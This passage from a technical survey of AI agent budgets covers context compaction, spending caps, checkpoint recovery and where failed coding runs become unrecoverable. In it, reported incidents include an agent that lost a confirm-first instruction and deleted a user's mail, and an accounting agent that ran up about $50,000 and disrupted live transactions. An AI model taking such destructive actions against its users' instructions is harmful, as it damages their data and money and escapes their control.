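Removing the detour from the history frees that space, but the cost depends on when the harness does it, because the cache works only up to the first change in the text. If the harness removes the detour immediately, nothing follows it and the first 40 steps stay in the cache. If the harness waits twenty steps, 40,000 tokens follow the detour, and the next call is charged the full price for them. That adds the price of 1.16 million cached tokens, while each call from then on saves the price of 20,000. It takes 58 calls to recover the added cost, so an agent with 30 calls left should keep the detour unless it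 needs the room. Deleting the detour also deletes the record of what didn't work, so the agent may make the same mistake again.

### When the context window is full

When the next prompt no longer fits in the context window, the harness has to end the run or shorten the history. A single mistake can cause this. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of agent runs that used more than their users intended, lists a case in which one image, encoded as text, overflowed the context by a factor of 31.

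In compaction, the model usually reads the old history and writes a summary. Ruan and colleagues' system avoids this step. While the agent works, the model adds a short note to each finished turn (its work on one user request). The harness also logs every tool call in one line and saves the full result outside the context window. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces older results with these notes and lines. Ruan and colleagues call this a fold. Each line has a label that the agent can use to look up the full result.

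They compared this with model-written summaries in the same harness on 75 tool-using tasks, such as scheduling exams from course announcements and email. In each session, the agent worked through 15 tasks in a row, so its history kept growing.

| | Folds with lookup | Model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 75 | 66 | 54 |
| Mean working time per task | 10.2 min | 16.3 min |
| Relative cost | 1 | 2.4 |
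| Median time for one fold or summary | 0.6 s | 101 s |
| Median context before | 242,000 tokens | 908,000 tokens |
| Median context after | 64,000 tokens | 58,000 tokens |

The difference in solved tasks doesn't measure how much information the summaries lost. The harness with summaries compacted its history only when a million-token window was 90% full, which happened just 24 times in the 75 tasks. Its calls therefore carried much longer histories, and these, rather than the summaries, may have caused some of its failures.

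A more direct test took the lookup tools away. On one session of 15 tasks, the full system solved 13, and it still solved 13 without its notebook of findings. Without the notebook or the lookup tools, it solved eight. Three of its seven failures there were timeouts or agent errors, so this is weak evidence that agents need the facts a fold removes.

Compaction frees room in the context window, but it can add steps and time. When the fold kept about 10,000 tokens of history, the harness folded 49 times per session, and the agent went back for removed content 144 times. When it kept 70,000, there were 13 folds and 12 lookups. The number of tasks solved rose from 11 to 13.5 of 15, though two runs with the same setting could differ by three tasks. Keeping 30,000 tokens cost the least. A small window has a similar effect. With a window of 128,000 tokens instead of a million, the system cost about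 the same per task, but it made 35% more model calls and took 16.4 minutes instead of 10.2.

Repairs are especially vulnerable to lost facts, because undoing a change often requires details that seemed unimportant earlier. Suppose an agent changes a server's timeout from 45 seconds to 10, and the summary records only that it shortened the timeout. If the change turns out to be wrong, the agent has to find the old value in a backup or guess it. Rerunning earlier commands may not recover it, since the setting is now 10. Ruan and colleagues warn that a repeated query may return different data and that a repeated write may take effect twice.

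An agent can also lose an instruction. ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, reports that this happened to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, in February 2026. She had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and had tested it on a dummy inbox. Her real inbox was so big that the agent lost the instruction and deleted her mail until she switched off the computer.

Some developers leave the history alone for this reason. Khan quotes a maintainer of smolagents, a framework for building agents, who decided against truncating steps because "that would introduce silent errors". Keeping the steps reduces hidden failures, but the agent fails visibly when the context window overflows. Compaction can also fail visibly. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported spending $235 in four days on an agent stuck in a compaction loop.

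### Money

A mistaken purchase differs from most other mistakes because the seller decides whether the agent can undo it.

Suppose a travel agent program has $500 to buy a ticket that costs $300, so its slack is $200. It buys a $220 ticket for the wrong day. If the airline refunds everything except a $30 fee, the program has $470 left and can still buy the right ticket. If the airline refunds nothing, the program has $280 left, which is too little to recover from the mistake. A refund that takes five days doesn't help if the fare has risen beyond the program's budget by then. The law may not help either, because *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for purchases by AI agents as murky.

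Some costs continue after the agent stops. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, points out that coding agents make it easy to set up web applications and services that charge for use. If an agent starts an oversized server at step 12 and finishes at step 30, the charges continue until someone turns the server off. Limits on steps or model fees can't prevent this.

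Almost all of the cost can then build up before someone notices. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project and nobody noticed for nearly five months. That averages about $12,000 a day.

### Time

Time passes both while the model generates output and while its tools run. Suppose each model call takes 15 seconds, most commands finish at once, and building the program takes six minutes. Twenty useless file reads then use 20 steps and take five minutes. A mistake that forces a second build uses only one step but takes more than six minutes, so it is worse than the reads under a deadline but not under a step limit.

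Waiting can also use up an agent's time without using much of its other budgets. When Ruan and colleagues removed the notebook and lookup tools for one session, the cost per task was only 3% higher than for the full system, but the working time rose from 7.8 to 21.7 minutes. Two tasks ended because they reached the benchmark's timeout, the only limit in the experiment. Part of the extra time may have come from 21 failed requests to the model provider that the harness had to repeat; the full system had none.

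A repair can use more of one budget to save another. If a service is overloaded, waiting a minute before trying again uses time but hardly any tokens. Having several sub-agents search for a fault at once saves time but uses more tokens. Compaction can also be slow. A model-written summary took 101 seconds, as long as three or four average model calls in the same harness, including their tool use. An agent with two minutes left might do better to finish with a nearly full context window than to spend time compacting it to make room for a longer repair.

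The person running an agent can often raise its step or token limit, but many deadlines are set outside the harness. A shop may hold the items in a basket for 15 minutes, and a meeting starts whether or not the agent has sent the corrected slides. If the harness has no record of such a deadline, it can't stop the agent in time or show it a countdown. The agent then has to work out the remaining time from what it has read, which requires access to a clock.

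### How the method of repair changes the cost

The simplest repair is to restart the whole task, which makes the agent repeat even the parts it got right. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved state from earlier in the run, repeats less, but it can create inconsistencies if other work already depends on what happened after the checkpoint.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. Its first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times. The next picks a time and sends the invitations. If the calendar data then turn out to have been out of date, the harness can restore the state from before the first subtask and rerun that subtask, but the invitations have already been sent and may be for a time that isn't on the new list. Yang and colleagues call such cases *commitment-sensitive*.

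Their system looks for a restore point that leaves finished work intact. It identifies the subtask that failed and considers only that subtask's checkpoints. It rejects any checkpoint if restoring it would discard a result that later work has used or go back past an effect that the designers have marked as irreversible. It then picks the latest remaining checkpoint, or restarts the whole task if none remains.

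They tested this on commitment-sensitive failures in three kinds of task. The table gives the median number of repeated actions and the median time from the failure to the next milestone:

| Method | Navigation | Scheduling form | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the whole task | 18 actions, 25.8 s | 29 actions, 34.7 s | 16.5 actions, 21.2 s |
| Restore a broad checkpoint | 4 actions, 7.0 s | not tested | 5 actions, 5.9 s |
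| Restore the start of the failed subtask | fails | fails | fails |
| Restore the latest safe checkpoint | 1 action, 2.5 s | 1 action, 1.1 s | 2 actions, 2.1 s |

An agent with ten steps left has too few to restart in any of these cases, but restoring the safe checkpoint leaves it at least eight steps for the rest of the task. When no later work depended on the failure, the choice of checkpoint hardly mattered, since all three kinds of restore repeated about five actions, compared with 10 to 21 for a restart.

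Yang and colleagues regard a restart as always safe, if wasteful. Ruan and colleagues' warning about repeated writes suggests that a restart is safe only if it also resets the outside world. In the calendar example, restarting would send a second set of invitations unless the agent first cancelled the old ones. Cancelling them would involve every guest, even though undoing looks like the easy part of the repair.

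An agent also can't count on having a safe checkpoint to return to. In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, the system blocked 12 because no checkpoint was safe. The researchers chose these cases, so the share is a poor guide to ordinary use, but a run that must be able to recover from such a failure needs enough budget left for a full restart. The experiments cover only failures that raise a visible signal, such as a timeout or an error message, and use restore points that people reviewed in advance. They measure the undoing and redoing of work but leave out the delay and most of the diagnosis, which were the largest part of what the mistake used up in the date-parsing example.

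*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests whether diagnosing failures is worth the resources it uses. The harness gives recovery its own budget, with separate limits on attempts, waiting time, cost and the depth of nested repairs. After a failure, it infers the likely cause and picks a matching repair. For example, it retries after a timeout, corrects malformed tool arguments, and fetches new data to replace stale data.

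On 100 tasks with artificial faults and one recovery attempt, this approach succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for planning the whole task again and 85.3% for simply retrying. The gap narrowed when the methods had more attempts, which makes sense because an agent can then choose wrongly and still recover. The tools in this experiment behaved predictably and the faults fell into known classes, so diagnosis was probably easier than it would be in a real codebase.

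### How runs exceed their caps

All the calculations above assume that a limit stops the run where it is supposed to, but money limits often don't. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran a budget or spent more than the user expected, all from public reports on 21 open-source projects. The largest loss one user reported was about $2,150. The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently built software, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having such reports.

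The catalogue has 110 cases, including 47 related entries such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27. In another 22, the software reported costs wrongly or not at all. A second reader often sorted the cases differently, so these counts are rough. Developers fixed some of the faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case where the fix came before any user had paid.

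Several kinds of cap failed in Khan's tests:

- A limit on the number of calls doesn't limit their price. In a reproduction of one retry loop, with a cap of about half a cent, agents with such limits spent up to 1,395% of the cap.
- A check after each call comes too late for the call that crosses the limit, so the agent always gets one call too many.
- Sub-agents that share a budget can all check it before any of them pays. If $1.00 is left and two of them each start a call for $0.80, they spend $1.60. This kind of race broke the cap in all 30 test runs, and in none of 30 when the software made the sub-agents take turns.
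- Some models produce hidden reasoning that the user pays for but that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover, so an estimate made before the call may be too low. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own settings for limiting reasoning as the main cap.

The remedy for most of these is to reserve the highest possible cost before each call, refuse the call if the reservation doesn't fit within the budget, and return the unused part afterwards. Khan built a software library that does this, and it never exceeded its cap in the live tests. A four-line counter using the same estimate did equally well for a single agent.

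Reserving too much money for each call can make a run unrecoverable when little of the budget is left. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what a call turns out to cost. If an agent has $1.00 left and the last call of its repair would cost $0.25, a fivefold reservation comes to $1.25, so the software refuses the call and the repair fails with $1.00 unspent. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation down to roughly the real cost, but takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or about 40 to 70 seconds over 40 calls.

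### Hard caps and warnings

A *hard cap* stops spending at the limit, while a *soft cap* only sends a warning. Willison argues that hard caps should be the default for services that charge by use, because a warning sent at midnight does nothing until someone reads it. In September 2026, Amazon's cloud service began offering some customers a monthly limit that pauses a project. Google's cloud service introduced spending caps in July.

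A warning may leave little time to stop an agent's mistake. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes an accounting agent at an unnamed financial company that had to resolve discrepancies in a ledger (retold in Churchill, 2026, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*). The agent met a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid API calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

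That is more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 each. If the calls were evenly spread, a manager who read a warning after half an hour would already have lost at least $25,000. A hard cap of 200 calls would have stopped the agent after about $670. Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve, and that it be required to propose changes to a ledger instead of writing them directly. The spending cap alone would have limited the bill, but a few calls might still have disrupted the transactions.

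Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, although the usual objection to hard spending caps is that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. The objection is stronger when an agent is in the middle of a repair, because a cap can stop a fix that needed one more dollar and leave the system half changed.

Removing the cap is a risky way to avoid this. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive named Jenkins whose account for coding agents charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. He didn't think about it until he saw the total. Many of his employees have limits and must ask for approval when they reach them. A cap like this, which pauses the agent and keeps its work, lets a person decide whether the rest of the repair is worth paying for.

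## At which step do real agent runs become unrecoverable?

For real coding runs, researchers can estimate the prefix value V but can't calculate the slack, because nobody knows the cost to go after each step. To estimate V, they return the agent to a chosen point in a failed run, let it continue from there many times, and take the share of continuations that succeed. Shen and colleagues did this throughout 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps, using 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

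### How to resume a failed run in the middle

To resume a run after step t, the software starts a fresh copy of the task environment and reruns the first t recorded commands. After each command, it compares the output and the changed files with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps and the names of temporary files. If anything else differs, the researchers drop the run. Otherwise, the agent receives the recorded conversation up to step t, with nothing added, and continues with the remaining 100 − t steps. Each continuation can take a different course, and it succeeds if the resulting code passes the task's tests.

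Measuring every step precisely would take too many continuations. Shen and colleagues first ran eight continuations each from the start of the run, every fifth step up to step 50, and every tenth step after that. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring tested steps, they tested steps in between to narrow down where the drop occurred. They then aimed for 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop.

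They use these definitions:

- The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop in V, after smoothing that removes any rises.
- A loss is *sudden* if this drop makes up at least half of the total loss, and *gradual* otherwise.
- The *certified point of no return* uses the threshold of 0.15 described earlier. In practice, all 24 of 24 continuations have to fail, because a single success would raise the upper confidence bound on V to 0.19.

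Suppose V starts at 0.60 and falls to 0.50 at step 10, to 0.10 at step 20 and to 0 at step 30. Step 20 is decisive, and the loss is sudden because 0.40 of the 0.60 is lost at that step. If V instead fell by 0.20 at each of these steps, the loss would be gradual, and calling any one of them decisive would be arbitrary.

### Which failures the method can measure

The agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weights model, running in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent. About 380 of its 1,200 runs failed, more than half of them on the 28 tasks it never solved. V is probably close to zero from the start on those tasks, so no later step can lower it much.

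Shen and colleagues therefore chose runs from the 84 failures on the 21 tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Their results describe tasks that the agent can solve, but not reliably. In most of its other failures, the agent may never have had a real chance of success.

The need to rebuild the environment excluded more runs. Of the 94 runs the researchers tried to replay, 70 (74%) matched the record. Most of the other 24 printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. A live website or an inbox usually can't be rebuilt, so the method leaves out these settings, where mistakes are hardest to undo.

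### Where the coding agent lost its runs

The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. This gap had a median of two steps in the 17 runs where recoverability was lost suddenly and 13 steps in the 30 where it was lost gradually.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, so the agent usually lost its chance of success while it was still working out what was wrong. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, while 81% were steps that only read something. Reading made up 75% of all steps, though, so it wasn't especially dangerous.

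In one run where recoverability dropped suddenly, the agent was investigating a proxy failure in requests, a Python library for web traffic. At step 24, it decided that a security fix in Python explained the failure, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test this. Six of 16 continuations succeeded from just before the script, but only two of 24 from just after it. The point of no return came at step 29, six steps before the agent first edited the code.

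In a run on the algebra library SymPy, six of eight continuations succeeded after step 5. Over the next twenty or so steps, the agent pursued a wrong idea about one function, and V declined gradually until the point of no return at step 28.

The agent usually had plenty of steps left when a run reached its point of no return. In the per-run data, the median point of no return is step 31, which leaves 69 steps, more than the agent's average run of 61. At least half of the budget remained in 30 of the 47 runs, and ten steps or fewer remained in only six. A better policy could probably have restored the files and solved many of these tasks, so most runs were policy failures at that point and not yet effective dead ends.

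The runs that ended at the step limit reached their point of no return at step 67 on average, compared with step 28 for runs in which the agent submitted a patch.

### How exact are these positions?

The decisive step is hard to identify exactly. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their measurements, they found the same decisive step in only 28% of repetitions, and one within three steps of it in 47%. The main problem is gradual losses, where chance can decide which of several small drops looks largest. The early median is therefore more reliable than the exact step reported for any one run.

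Shen and colleagues regard the point of no return as more robust, but it also has a margin of error. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail 24 times in a row about 8% of the time. In one run on the documentation program Sphinx, the certified point of no return is step 76, but the smoothed V falls by about 0.2 at step 98. These results can't both be right, because V should already have been below 0.15 at step 76, too low to fall by 0.2 later.

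The threshold also counts runs as lost when they still have a small chance of success. In two runs, the point of no return is step 0, before the agent had done anything, even though the agent had solved each of these tasks in two of its eight original runs.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses an even looser test for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers restored saved simulator states from 51 failed runs and let the robot continue four times from each state, with the steps it had left. Their point of no return is the first tested state from which the estimated success rate stays at or below 0.1, which with four continuations means no successes. A robot with a 30% chance of success would still fail all four about 24% of the time. Requiring the same result at every later tested state reduces the risk of calling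 a recoverable state unrecoverable, but it can't help much when few tested states remain.

V can also rise during a run. In one run on the web framework Django, two of eight continuations started after step 60 succeeded, but all eight started after step 70 did. The agent still failed, with a point of no return at step 93. Only two of the 47 runs had a rise too large to attribute to chance, so V rarely recovered after a large drop.

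### Did the agent lose its chances or only its steps?

V can fall because the agent adopts a bad idea or because it has fewer steps left. In the control described earlier, which gave the agent the full 100 steps at every point, the decisive step moved later by more than three steps in four of ten runs:

| Run | Decisive step, remaining budget | Decisive step, full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 6 | 21 |
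| matplotlib | 6 | 41 |
| SymPy, first run | 71 | 100 |
| SymPy, second run | 46 | 100 |

Both SymPy runs originally ended at the step limit. When given a fresh 100 steps from the last point tested, the agent could still succeed, so running out of steps explains at least the final part of the loss.

The matplotlib result is harder to attribute to the budget. At step 6, the budgets in the two conditions differ by only six steps, and the original run took 57 steps. The control used eight continuations per point on a task the agent rarely solved, so a few chance successes could have moved the largest drop. The more precise measurement for this run, which used 32 continuations on each side and the remaining budget, still shows the drop at step 6.

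The control suggests that the shrinking budget doesn't explain most of the early losses, at least for this agent. Only 6% of continuations ran out of steps when the original run had ended in a submission, compared with 62% when it had ended at the limit.

For a weaker agent, the budget matters much more. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, in the same harness:

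| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 68% | 34% |
| Average length of a run | 61 steps | 85 steps |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Median position of the decisive step | 28% | 27% |
| Sudden and gradual losses | 17 and 30 | 20 and 40 |
| Continuations that ran out of steps | 31% | 58% |
| Decisive step later with the full budget | 4 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |

The median positions are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that agents' runs become unrecoverable early. The control shows that the smaller model's 27% is partly due to a limit that was too tight for it. With a higher limit, the same agent's runs might have stayed recoverable for longer.

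Both agents also come from the same family of models and worked on the same benchmark. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) offers some evidence on stronger models. In its tasks, an agent builds on its own code over several stages, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed every stage in only 17.8% of its runs. Failures began early here too. Across the models tested, agents passed 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

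This gap may arise because broken code makes the next stage harder, because hard tasks contain many hard stages, or both. Only resuming the agent from repaired code would show how much each explanation contributes. A run counts as solved only if every stage receives full credit, so after one failed stage it cannot count as solved, however much budget remains.

### When does a loop become fatal?

Small web agents often fail by repeating themselves. In Ishmam and Marino's experiments, one agent ended about 97% of its test runs in a loop before any training, and still got stuck in more than 15% after training on a stronger model's full responses. The point of failure could reasonably be either the step at which the loop starts or the step after which too little budget remains to finish the task.

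Suppose a web agent has a limit of 30 steps and starts clicking back and forth between two pages at step 8. Leaving the loop and finishing the task would take ten steps. After step 20, the agent has ten steps left and can still succeed, so the first fatal step is step 21, thirteen steps after the loop began. If finishing took only three steps, the first fatal step would be step 28. If two agents start looping at the same step, the one closer to its goal reaches its first fatal step later.

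Ishmam and Marino studied this difference in 200 failed runs from three small web agents. Two people, who saw neither each other's answers nor the teacher model's, marked the first fatal step. The researchers then compared both this step and the start of the loop with the step that the teacher, GPT-5.5, had marked:

| Failure point | Teacher too early | Teacher exact | Teacher too late |
|---|---|---|---|
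| Remaining budget no longer suffices | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Inescapable loop starts | about two thirds | about a quarter | about 10% |

The teacher's task was to name the first erroneous step, the earliest one that "set the trajectory on the path to failure", and its prompt didn't mention the budget. A correct answer will usually be a step before the budget runs short, so the 93% doesn't mean that the teacher misread nearly every run. The loop reading is closer to the teacher's task, which may be why the teacher matched it more often, but the teacher still named an earlier step in most runs.

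In the 15 failed runs used for training data, the teacher placed the first mistake, on average, around step 3 of a 29-step run. The researchers kept only the steps before the marked mistakes, which came to 29 of the 432 steps. When the teacher took over from the marked steps, it completed 14 of the 15 tasks, so a stronger agent could still recover nearly all of these runs. This isn't surprising, since the teacher had almost the whole budget to work with.

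The human marks are also estimates. To find the first fatal step, an annotator must work out the shortest way to finish from each page, and an annotator who missed a shortcut would place the mark too early. Finding the shortest way is easier on a small shopping site than in a large code repository, where even an expert may not know how many steps a fix would take.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) avoids human labels by comparing successful and failed runs on the same task. Its simulated websites record the exact state after every action, so software can find the last state that both runs share. After that state, the failed run may have taken a wrong branch, stopped too early, or continued when it should have stopped.

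This shared state marks where the runs diverged, but the failed run may still have been recoverable long afterwards. The most common wrong branch began by opening an item's page, and an agent can usually go back from there. Continuing too long is closer to a budget problem, because the agent was one action from success but used more steps on something else. Two small agents, GUI-Owl and Fara, used 48% of their extra actions to move between pages, while OpenAI's agent used 64% of its extra actions to open more items.

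### Where human and model judges place the first mistake

Most research on failed agents relies on someone reading the trajectory and marking the first mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected such labels for 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Their annotators looked for a decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and that led the task away from a solution. Two annotators marked each run independently, and their agreement on the step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

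Agents often recovered from a first mistake in the same data, solving the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained one. However, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The best of six models found the step marked as the first mistake in only 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

Shen and colleagues tested whether such labels identify the steps where an agent loses its chances. They gave four OpenAI models the instructions from Rahman and colleagues' study, and a person with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the 47 failed runs. The table shows where the labels fell:

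| Position of the label | Four models, 47 runs each | One person, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 | 3 |
| At the decisive drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 |

The researchers also ran continuations from just before and just after the labelled steps. V didn't fall at 64 of the 95 distinct steps the models had marked, or at five of the ten steps they tested from the person's labels. This comparison is stronger evidence than the table because it doesn't depend on the uncertain location of the decisive step.

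The models erred in different directions. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tended to mark early steps, and each also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked later steps and more often found no mistake in a failed run. The human reader marked a mistake in only one of ten successful runs, but also marked the mistake too late in most failed runs. In the 23 failed runs where this person marked a mistake, the median marked step was 42% of the way through, while the median decisive step was 24% of the way through.

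A likely reason is that a wrong idea is easier to see once the agent acts on it. Edits make up 31% of the models' labels but only 6% of the decisive steps. In the requests run, the two GPT-6 models marked step 24, where the agent settled on its explanation. The person marked step 29. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked step 35, where the agent first changed the code.

But a step can be a mistake even if V doesn't fall there. V is based on what the same agent usually does, so it falls very little when the agent makes an error that it nearly always makes. Suppose an agent misreads a certain error message in 90% of its attempts and never recovers, but always succeeds when it reads the message correctly. V is 0.10 before the message and 0 after the misreading, so the mistake that ruins the run lowers V by only 0.10. If the agent always misread the message, V wouldn't fall at all. A reader could still correctly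 mark this step as a mistake, and a better agent would avoid it.

Differences in definition also help explain why other researchers place the critical error later. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each of 486 failed runs from customer-service and coding tasks, and found that critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run. They define the critical error as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success if the rest of the run had then gone correctly. V instead assumes that the real agent continues the run with its usual weaknesses.

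The point at which a run becomes unrecoverable also depends on the task. A customer-service agent may spend most of a run collecting information, with little opportunity to make an unrecoverable mistake until it places a wrong order. Annotators agreed less often on the coding tasks, which averaged about 120 steps, than on the customer-service tasks, so the exact positions are less certain for coding.

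Qi and colleagues also counted 331 non-critical errors in 50 failed runs from older benchmarks, and found that the agents later repaired 61.9% of them. Their diagnostic system still treats a repaired error as a possible cause of failure if the repair came after more than half of the run had gone by. They call this "budget debt". The half-run threshold is only a rough substitute for knowing the slack.

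Many automatic judges never test their answers. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which an ideal action would have reversed the failure, but its judge identifies that step only by reasoning from the record. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished run can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. It proposes resuming the same agent from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the suspected cause.

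By that standard, the measurements of Shen and colleagues show where an agent's chances fell but don't prove why. In the matplotlib run, the obvious explanation for the drop at step 6 is that the agent looked for the cause in the wrong class. A researcher could test this by removing that idea from the history, leaving the files as they are, and resuming the run. If the agent began to succeed again, the idea was at least partly responsible for the drop. If it kept failing, something else in the history would have to explain the drop.

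*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis by replaying the run with an intervention at the suggested step. It does not claim that a successful intervention identifies the earliest cause. An agent might form a wrong idea at step 5 and still be easy to correct at step 12, before it has used many steps or changed any files.

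## How many failures does a larger budget rescue?

An agent that reaches its budget limit may have been a few steps from success, or it may have been stuck and would have failed on any budget. Researchers can vary the budget in three ways to find out, each suited to a different question.

### Resuming, rerunning and cutting

**Resuming** continues the stopped run with a larger budget, keeping its files, history and mistakes. If the agent then succeeds, the goal was still reachable from where the run stopped, so the run was in an effective dead end rather than a dead end. If the agent fails again, the goal may still have been reachable, because the agent may have overlooked a repair.

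**Rerunning** starts the task again under a higher cap. It measures how the cap affects the success rate on a task, but it can't show whether the old run was still recoverable, because the new run may never make the mistake that held up the old one.

**Cutting** means letting runs finish under a high cap and then counting only the successes that came within a lower one. A run that succeeded after 4 million tokens counts as a success at a cap of 5 million and a failure at 2 million. This saves compute, since one set of runs gives results for every lower cap, but it assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap. An agent that sees its budget might have submitted its best guess earlier. The measured success rate also can't fall as the cap rises, because a success at one cap counts at every higher cap.

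Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of its runs, and its successes never take more than 2 million tokens. If researchers rerun the task once for each of 100 failed runs, with the cap doubled from 5 million to 10 million tokens, about 40 of the reruns will succeed. The higher cap didn't cause these successes, since just as many reruns would have succeeded at the old cap. Researchers who measure a rescue rate by rerunning failed tasks therefore need to compare it with the success rate of reruns at the old cap.

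Resuming a failed run is the only way to test whether a larger budget would have rescued that particular run, and few experiments do this. The closest example is the control by Shen and colleagues, which restored ten failed runs and gave the agent a fresh 100 steps. The experiments below all either rerun tasks or cut runs short.

### Successes that a low cap hides

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets well above the usual ones. The harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens and accepted up to 999 answers per run. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the harness had saved the answer. The researchers then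 cut the runs at lower caps to see what the extra tokens had added:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the test | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
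| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 tasks, so the average gain is between one and two tasks. The gain varied widely across models.

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from a budget that is already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On Terminal-Bench, agents had already made most of the gains possible from a larger budget by 7.3 million tokens.

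In AISI's own suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models also solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. Under AISI's earlier cap of 2.5 million, all of those successes would have counted as failures. On a much longer exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A token cap affects long tasks first. For each of 289 software and security tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The lowest token count among observed successes is an upper bound on the tokens needed to finish a task from the start. If that count is above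 the cap, there may still be a way to finish within the cap, but no tested agent has found one.

The token budget affects a common measure of progress, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given probability. For the best current models on AISI's security tasks, the 80% horizon is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

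### Failures that remain with a larger budget

In other experiments, agents often hit their caps but gained little from higher ones. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a network of government AI institutes ran two unnamed models, E and F, ten times on each task of two security benchmarks. On Cybench, the harder benchmark, Model E hit the cap of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Yet a separate experiment with 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and cutting the runs at lower caps showed that the gains had tapered off before 1 million.

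Model E used much of its budget on repetition. In 29% of its runs it made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row, and in 55% it wrote nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps. In one run it wrote that it was giving up but did not stop, and later wrote it again.

Model F hit the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, mainly because it gave up sooner. The share of failures that end at a limit therefore depends on how readily an agent gives up, and is a poor estimate of how many failures a higher limit would prevent.

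Faults in the test environment caused some of the other failures. One task needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. Another task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. A better agent might have worked around these faults, but more tokens would not have fixed them.

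Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, measured rescue rates directly. They gave nine models 88 challenges in which an agent has to work out how a compiled program behaves and recover a hidden string. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ended at the money cap, 19% at a cap on planning rounds, and 25% when the agent gave up. The researchers then reran some of the failed challenges with one setting changed. The counts below follow from their rounded rates:

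| Model | Change | Failures rerun | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $5 instead of $3 | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| GPT-5 | $5 instead of $3 | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| GPT-5 | 50 planning rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 1 (11%) |
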